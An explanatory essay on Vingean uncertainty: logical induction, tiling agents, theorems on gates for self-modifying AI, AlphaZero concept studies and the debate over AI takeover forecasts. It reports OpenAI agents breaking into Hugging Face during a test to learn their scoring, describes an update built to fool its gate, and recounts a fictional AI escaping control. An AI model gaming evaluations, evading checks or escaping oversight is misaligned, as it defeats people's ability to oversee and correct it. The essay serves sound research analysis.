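In the same period, Yudkowsky wrote definitions for the website Arbital that gave separate names to ideas earlier writers had treated as one.

Arbital presents Vinge's Principle as the nonfictional form of Vinge's Law, although the law is about how a character thinks and the principle is about which action an agent will take.

Vingean uncertainty is the observer's state of mind. Only one part of it, the doubt about the agent's next action, follows from Vinge's Principle. To become more confident about the result, the observer needs evidence of the agent's ability and goals, as the comparison between Kasparov and the random player showed.

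Yudkowsky was explicit that the limit on prediction is narrow. In defining Vingean uncertainty, he denied that "we are epistemically helpless and can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves". He was rejecting both his own view of 1996 and what Vinge had told Wired the year before.

Yudkowsky thought people could sometimes draw conclusions without knowing the goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were an efficient way to move electrical power, even if they didn't know what the power was for. Bostrom had made a similar inference in 1998 about agents that compete for scarce energy. Yudkowsky's version doesn't require competition, since almost any large project goes better with less waste.

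The newest term was cognitive uncontainability, which describes an agent whose possible strategies people can't all hold in their minds. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) says this depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. Even an agent playing tic-tac-toe is containable only while it is confined to the game. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

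An agent can be uncontainable without being smart. It may search among possibilities that people find hard to picture, and Yudkowsky thought most anecdotes about surprising AI programs were of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein describe one, which Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. A program that improved circuits by trial and selection was assigned to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers considered relevant.

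Arbital states that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, because of Vinge's Principle. A domain is rich if more computing power keeps finding better solutions. The inference needs some care, because someone who can't predict an action may still be able to list it among the options. In a chess position with 37 legal moves, a novice can list all 37, and a chess program's next move must be among them. But the novice can't list the program's possible strategies, because with 37 moves at every turn there are almost 70 million ways to play the next five. An agent that could only answer yes or no would be easy to contain in this sense, even if its answers were unpredictable, provided it had no other way to affect the world.

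Strong uncontainability also requires the agent to know facts that people lack, as with an air conditioner in the eleventh century. Yudkowsky contrasts the air conditioner with a plan to cool a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, which people of that time might have understood. Chess never presents this problem, because the players know all the rules. When Deep Blue's team misjudged a move, they hadn't done enough calculations, and they could eventually do enough to see that the move was sound.

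The air conditioner example is milder than Vinge's comparison between people and dogs, because someone could have explained the machine to its eleventh-century viewer. Strong uncontainability therefore leaves open whether people could learn to understand a solution they had failed to recognize.

### Trusting a later estimate

Yudkowsky suggested that Vingean reflection might be much more common than building a successor. When a chess player decides to think for another minute, the smarter agent is the same player a minute later. The player can't know in advance what they will conclude, or there would be no reason to keep thinking, but they also wouldn't bother if the extra thinking were likely to be aimed at losing.

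In September 2016 Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI published a formal model of a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it thinks for longer. They called the reasoner a logical inductor and described it in terms of a market.

Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day a slow theorem prover may settle more statements, the reasoner announces new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is reasonably fast if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The paper's main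 result is an algorithm that meets this standard.

The reasoner's good properties all follow from the requirement that traders can't exploit its prices. If a simple program prints an endless list of true statements whose proofs get longer and longer, the prices of those statements must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. Otherwise a trader could keep buying statements well below $1, waiting for the proofs and collecting the difference. Similarly, if no fast method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, because any other price would let a trader profit.

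*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares the reasoner to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, whose colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan produced brilliant results, often without rigorous proofs. In the paper's account, Hardy checks enough of these results to start expecting the next ones to be true, even though he can't predict what they will be and some have proofs far beyond him.

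The reasoner can also set prices for statements about its own future prices, and this is where Vingean reflection comes in. It is not enough for the reasoner to expect its probabilities to stay the same on average. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim might expect to learn the truth tomorrow and then believe the exact opposite. The average of tomorrow's possible beliefs would still be 50%, although this person would have no trust at all in tomorrow's judgment. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted something closer to this:

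> Pr<sub>now</sub>(φ | Pr<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p

In words, if the reasoner learns that it will later give the statement φ a probability above p, it should already give φ a probability of at least about p. Suppose a reasoner thinks a conjecture is 50% likely to be true, then learns that after a year's work it will be more than 90% sure of it. It should move to about 90% at once, before knowing what the work will turn up. The Löbian obstacle came from the principle "if φ is provable, then φ is true". The formula replaces that principle with a similar one about high confidence.

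The formula is not quite right. Let φ be the statement "I will later give this statement a probability below p". If the reasoner learns that its later probability for φ will be above p, then φ is false, so the probability it gives φ now should drop to nearly zero. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues proved avoids this by making the condition take effect gradually as the later probability rises past p. The reasoner then never gets exact information about its future belief, so the paradox doesn't arise.

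If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor based on it comes to expect that no contradiction will appear in any proof up to a given length, for any length that a computer can calculate. But Gödel's theorem still applies, and the inductor never becomes sure that there is no contradiction at all. This may matter little for an agent judging its successors, since a successor will only act on proofs of finite length.

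Garrabrant and colleagues state the larger limits themselves. Their guarantees hold only in the long run, and the researchers can say little about how long that is. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. The algorithm also uses computing power so inefficiently that they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

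A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next. The self-trust theorem therefore gives a parent grounds to accept a successor's later conclusions, but doesn't show how the successor will use them. Similarly, a chess player can trust a stronger friend to judge every position correctly without knowing whether the friend wants to win. The theorem also covers only the same reasoner after more time, which is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity, in which a mind runs faster, than to a successor with a new and better design.

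### The dispute over relevance

Many people who read MIRI's work doubted that anyone would build an AI system it applied to. The best record of their doubts is the Open Philanthropy Project's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). While deciding whether to give MIRI a grant, Open Philanthropy asked four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts to assess the papers.

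Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote the paper closest to Vingean reflection. They extended an existing program for checking mathematical proofs so that it could reason about its own proofs. A system built on this could approve a new version of itself, which could approve another, and so on up to a limit. That limit depended on how strong an assumption about very large sets the designers were willing to make. One adviser gave the example of an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

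An outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that it might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

The advisers questioned whether the problem was real. One expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic when it helps but do not work by proving theorems. Another thought people would probably end up with systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". That description fits the neural networks companies have built since well.

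In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He also agreed that well-designed reasoners using probability would probably not meet the same problems, and observed that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He explained that MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7".

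He did not accept that heuristics solved the problem. He argued that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either, and that problems with self-reference also arise outside logic. This argument has some force against a designer who is trying to approximate an ideal method, but less against a system that learns from experience how far to trust its own judgment, as people seem to do.

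One adviser suggested that designers could get around the obstacle more easily by giving an agent enough trust for a large, fixed number of successors, or by letting it improve one component at a time. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. A large fixed number would help in a sense, he said, but nobody at MIRI wanted to run these agents. They wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning broke down when applied to themselves, and a workaround would hide the failure they were studying.

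This position is consistent, but it makes the work hard to judge. If the aim is insight, the work doesn't fail just because its agents resemble nothing anyone would build. Its value then depends on whether the insight applies to real systems, and in 2016 neither side had much evidence about that.

Another complaint, from a reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", one of two papers whose ideas led to logical induction, concerned guarantees that hold only in the long run. The reviewer pointed out that a system can miss a whole class of patterns and still be safe if it is suitably unsure of itself, whereas a system with the long-run guarantee might be certain of something false, provided it would correct the mistake with more computing power. This objection applies just as well to logical induction. The reviewer preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common method for training programs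 by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good its situation is, and they had produced a corrected version that performed better. Soares agreed that this was a good area to work in, but he expected other people to do it without MIRI's help.

Both sides expected that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Soares thought the real disagreement was that he expected such systems to be much harder to make safe without that understanding than the advisers did, and that he had more hope that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Neither belief has much to do with Löb's theorem, so no result about proof-based agents could have settled the argument.

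Some researchers have since returned to the idea that a machine should prove its changes safe. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification. She thinks progress in verification and in large language models has made this idea worth revisiting.

Before the reviews came in, Yudkowsky had written to Open Philanthropy that wherever MIRI's current solution looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject that still confused them. He thought anything a designer could really use in a safe AI would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent five years on the problem would think it obvious.

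## Since 2016: new results on trust, and evidence from superhuman systems

Logical induction gave MIRI's researchers a model of a reasoner that trusts its own later beliefs, but that reasoner makes no decisions. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared in 2018, treats decision-making as one piece of a wider problem, which it illustrates with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, can hold the whole game in mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't model all of it, and she is made of the same parts as everything else, so she can alter herself or build something cleverer. Every real agent is in Emmy's position, although most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

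Demski and Garrabrant call the task of handing work to a more intelligent successor "robust delegation". The first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor has it in another, because it is much more intelligent. Earlier work had mostly ignored the successor's side of the problem, which is that it must serve someone whose wishes are inconsistent and who doesn't understand the situation, like an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. By asking the right questions, the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A successor with no ill will might therefore still not know what it would mean to serve its maker.

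People often delegate to their later selves. Someone visiting a new city may plan the driving route beforehand, but doesn't plan each footstep. An agent that tries to do this by formal rules can go wrong in two ways. If it trusts its later self because it trusts its own proofs, it meets the Löbian obstacle. If it trusts its later self for no reason, it can fall into what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it assumes that tomorrow's self will press it, so it never presses the button, and no single day proves the assumption wrong.

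MIRI was moving away from this research. It says it began focusing on the subject in 2013, switched to more engineering-heavy work from 2017 to 2020, and later turned to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. Yudkowsky and Soares had set up the team but had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. Soares had still been hopeful in 2016. Demski also lost his job. He wrote about it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) and went back to work on tiling before he had found new funding.

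### Trust between an agent and its later self

In August 2024, according to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski knew of no tiling theorem for the decision theory he favored, and one commenter thought the conjecture was probably false. Seven months later, he, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published three such theorems, which they call mathematical sketches, in *Understanding Trust*.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem stops a consistent system from proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". But an agent that is 99.9% sure no proof of 0 = 1 exists can assign that sentence a probability of 99.9%, while still assigning 0 = 1 a probability of zero. It can therefore trust the proofs of a successor with the same axioms almost completely.

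The remaining 0.1% need not grow as the chain gets longer, because every agent in the chain relies on the same axioms and has the same doubt about them. If the axioms are consistent, the doubt is mistaken at every step. Yudkowsky assumed that the risks were independent when he warned that small risks add up over many rewrites.

Armstrong didn't show that any such agent would tile. To show this, Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. A design tiles if the agent trusts its later selves in this sense. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and an AI system deciding whether to let people change it.

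Many ordinary agents fail this test, as a puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay is worth $45 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying is a pure loss, so an ordinary agent refuses. If that agent had thought about the game beforehand, it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in, so it has no motive to rewrite itself.

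The easiest of the three theorems concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behavior, and not on internal details such as its programming language. Suppose a robot is considering soldering its own circuits so that it will turn left tomorrow. It could instead pretend to solder them and turn left tomorrow anyway. The two plans look identical from outside and earn the same reward, so the robot never has a reason to prefer real soldering.

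The proof is short because this agent has already picked every future action, leaving its later self nothing to decide. This violates the Vingean principle, and no real agent could plan this way. Ten on-off sensors give 1,024 possible observations, and if each one allows two actions, the number of complete policies has 309 digits.

A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, as each observation comes in, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter offers it a red button and a green one, then erases its memory, tells it this is the second try, and offers the buttons again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other self pressed red, it will press red too. It would gain by rewriting itself, so it doesn't tile.

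Demski and colleagues can rule out these traps by assuming that the agent never falls into one, but they call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their main theorem replaces it with narrower ones. In terms of the robot, which is now considering whether to force its later self to turn left, the proof runs roughly like this:

1. Forcing the left turn is worth as much as pretending to force it and having the later self turn left anyway.
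2. That is worth no more than the best action available tomorrow.
3. The robot expects whatever its later self picks as best to be worth at least that much.
4. The robot knows that its later self will choose by this rule.
5. So the robot expects to do at least as well by leaving its later self alone.

The robot never has to know whether it will turn left or right, just as an employer can hire a good mathematician without first checking which number is prime. It also maximizes expected utility, which the proof-based agents of 2013 did not do.

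The third step is the weakest. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit this almost violates the Vingean principle. Suppose the later self will choose among a hundred boxes, and calculating how much money each one holds takes a long time. The agent needn't know which box is fullest, but it must value the choice at no less than the amount in that box. It may guess too high. An agent that always overrates its later self therefore meets the condition and never wants to change, so the theorem doesn't distinguish well-founded trust from complacency.

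Other restrictions matter as much. Each modification may change only one response, and it can't set off further modifications. The theorem also rules out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so the agent might still modify itself when the two options are tied. The later self follows the same rule, with the same initial beliefs and the same values, even if those values are bad. It may have seen more, but it isn't a better thinker with a new design, which was the case that made the problem interesting.

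In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says that researchers might fully solve tiling for agents with limited computing power without learning much about the practical problem of trust between humans and AI. In a later post, *Coherent Care*, he is still choosing among ideas for his next theorem. He also describes a drawback of updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on its initial beliefs but the theory doesn't specify what those should be. A logical inductor's early prices can be absurd, so an updateless agent that started from them would be bound by commitments it made when it knew almost nothing.

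### Learning to trust, and checks that cannot work in general

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, weakens the doubtful third step. If an agent undervalues its later self's choice by at most some amount, that error can make a modification look better by at most the same amount. When the agent repeatedly faces the same kinds of choice and learns from the rewards, the error shrinks to zero on average.

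This makes the assumption much easier to believe for routine decisions. But an agent may build a more intelligent successor only once, with no earlier rounds to learn from, and an average can be close to zero even if a few errors are enormous. To guarantee the best possible result, the follow-up either assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent of one another or requires the agent to explore. Exploring carries little risk with buttons and boxes, but trying out a successor that might be dangerous is the risk the agent wanted to avoid.

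An agent that doesn't trust itself to act well may never learn that it could have. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also let itself sink. If it isn't sure which it will do, it may stay on the shore forever. An agent that planned all its actions in advance would jump in, but it would also assume that it always acts as planned. That assumption is dangerous for, say, a cleaning robot in a room where radiation can scramble its circuits. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with unlimited computing power would act almost perfectly if it was almost certain that it would act well. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions that it doesn't take.

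Two papers from 2026 examine what an automatic check could establish about an AI's successor. AI agents now propose changes to their own code and instructions, and often another program, a gate, decides whether to accept them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can always reach a verdict, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate. The update runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If it were right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, another program could work through all the possible choices, take the more likely verdict and always be right, which the first result rules out.

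This reverses the usual roles in Vinge's Principle. The gate fails because the update can predict the gate, and the update can be a very simple program. So the theorem isn't evidence that smarter minds are harder to predict. It also doesn't rule out a gate that never approves a bad update but sometimes rejects good ones. A gate that rejected everything would meet that description. Moser and colleagues don't show how many good updates a cautious gate would have to reject.

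They also describe a way to restore the guarantees. If the gate tests each proposal for a fixed time and considers only a limited number of proposals, it can find one that improves the test score whenever one exists. But they construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, each update might make a program slightly faster at the tested tasks and slightly more careless with any task that takes longer than the test. Demski and Garrabrant had discussed the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone selects hard for a high score.

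*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can decide whether a safety property will survive a system's changes to itself. Adding a supervisor that can also modify itself doesn't remove the problem, because the supervisor would need certifying too. Checking the system after each change would let the new version act before it had been checked. Like Rice's theorem, these results don't rule out checking a particular system that engineers have built to be easy to check.

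### Move 37

How often people fail to foresee what a superhuman system does, and whether they can make sense of it afterwards, are empirical questions. The most famous example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, some of whom thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate what a person would play. David Silver of DeepMind told Wired that the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its own search favored it.

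Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe AlphaGo's move 37 as an exceptionally strong new idea and an example of machine knowledge that people lacked. The move fits Vinge's Principle well, but people remember it because it was so surprising, so it can't show how often AlphaGo surprised anyone.

AlphaGo also failed to predict Lee in the same match. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game helped him win it, and AlphaGo had given that move about the same tiny chance. The prediction argument allows for a stronger player failing to predict a weaker one.

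### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut and colleagues searched systematically for more ideas like move 37. They studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero explores possible lines of play, and its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. They compared the numbers for positions in the line AlphaZero preferred with those for positions in lines it judged worse. They treated a pattern that consistently separated the two as a candidate concept, meaning a piece of knowledge that had led AlphaZero to choose its plan.

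Schut and colleagues rejected more than 98% of the candidate concepts. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

They then tested some of the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

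| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then drew it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opponent's king, which several moves later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. A strong player can follow every step once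 shown it, and provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined such ideas. One of them called one of its plans a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

The evidence that the players learned something is encouraging but limited. The study had only four players, and no comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for odd moves.

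The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so it also measured how well people could predict a stronger player. Before the lesson, some of the best players in the world predicted a quarter of AlphaZero's moves in positions that the researchers had picked for their difficulty. Afterwards they predicted nearly half. So people can get better at predicting a stronger player by studying it. This is consistent with the prediction argument, which implies that anyone who learns to predict more of AlphaZero's moves can also play more of them.

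The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers first removed every concept that a weaker program couldn't pick up from examples, which excluded most of the difficult cases. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to think that the rest may be harder to learn. They looked for human concepts, such as control of the center, in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The network's representations seem to become less like human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move. That doesn't mean people couldn't learn the network's concepts, because the grandmasters in the first study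 learned some AlphaZero concepts that also differed from the usual human ones.

### Two proofs from 2026

Mathematics is a cleaner test of understanding, because a proof has to show all its steps. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in the theory of computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

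The following month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a large body of data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer them with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

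People could have tried to predict three things about these proofs, and some were harder to predict than others. One was that AI would settle the problem at all. By October 2026, AI systems had solved several famous problems, so even someone with no idea how to solve such problems could reasonably expect AI to solve more. That forecast is like expecting Deep Blue to win. It didn't require knowing whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true, which experts had long disagreed about.

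Foreseeing the method was much harder. If Moshkovitz had been able to predict the new construction, she could have written the proof herself. This is the prediction argument again, applied where carrying out the idea takes little more than knowing it. But it isn't strong evidence about superhuman minds in particular, because mathematicians regularly fail to foresee one another's methods, and a human colleague's new construction would also have surprised her.

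At least for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, experts who could not find the proof themselves were able to follow it within weeks. This counts against Vinge's comparison between people and dogs, because dogs can't follow an explanation of television. It also matches the gap Yudkowsky described in 1996 between what people can invent and what they can comprehend.

The proof checker Lean has also verified versions of both proofs. It confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so people can be sure that a theorem is true even if nobody understands why. A novice watching Deep Blue had no such assurance about a strange move, and an engineer considering an AI system's plan for a power grid would not have it either. A proof moves in small steps from agreed axioms, while a plan depends on facts about the world that someone may have wrong. So experts' ease in following one proof is weak evidence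 that they could follow a plan of similar depth.

### When the goal is unknown

In all these cases, observers could predict the result without predicting the steps because they knew what the system was trying to do. AlphaGo and AlphaZero played to win, and the provers had to settle a statement that people had written. But when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, the evaluator METR concluded in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation* that they were mainly trying to learn how they would be scored. An observer who knows only the task that people set can be right about a system's ability and still wrong about the outcome.

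Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the difference between predicting steps and predicting results in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent machine with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, though they don't claim to know how. Part of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes human control, which they present as one of many possible illustrations. They think the outcome is easy to predict even though the details are hard, just as a novice playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing how the game will go.

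The comparison explains why failing to describe the machine's plan doesn't refute the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is correct. A chess program's goal is to beat its human opponent, and both sides start with equal forces. A very strong program that started without its queen could lose to a good human player. More importantly, nobody has given the machine in the book the goal of defeating humanity, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about what goals it would have.

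Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't reliably choose a superintelligence's goals, because training rewards behavior and doesn't settle what goals the system ends up with. They mainly compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the selection alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence's goals would be strange and hard to foresee, but that it would pursue almost any of them better by taking over the resources people need to live. This prediction rests on what nearly all goals have in common instead of on one known goal, as did Yudkowsky's earlier inference about the superconducting cables in an alien machine.

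In a critical review of the book in September 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill answered that training an AI system differs from evolution in ways that should make people more hopeful. Developers would be trying to make a system that keeps to their purposes in new surroundings, whereas evolution involved no such effort. They can watch the system in a huge variety of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can also shape its behavior much more precisely than natural selection could, look inside it to some extent, and train it away from seeking power. MacAskill also thought that a system with somewhat wrong goals would not necessarily be catastrophic.

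He disputes the forecast's premise about goals, which is its weakest part, rather than the chess comparison. If developers gave a superintelligence good goals, the same reasoning would imply a good outcome, reached by steps that nobody foresaw. But his remedies depend partly on testing, and testers can only try situations they have thought of. They would also be testing the system before it had the abilities that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. In chess and mathematics, people could write the goal down, so they did not have to work out how much a weaker system's behavior reveals about a stronger one's goals.
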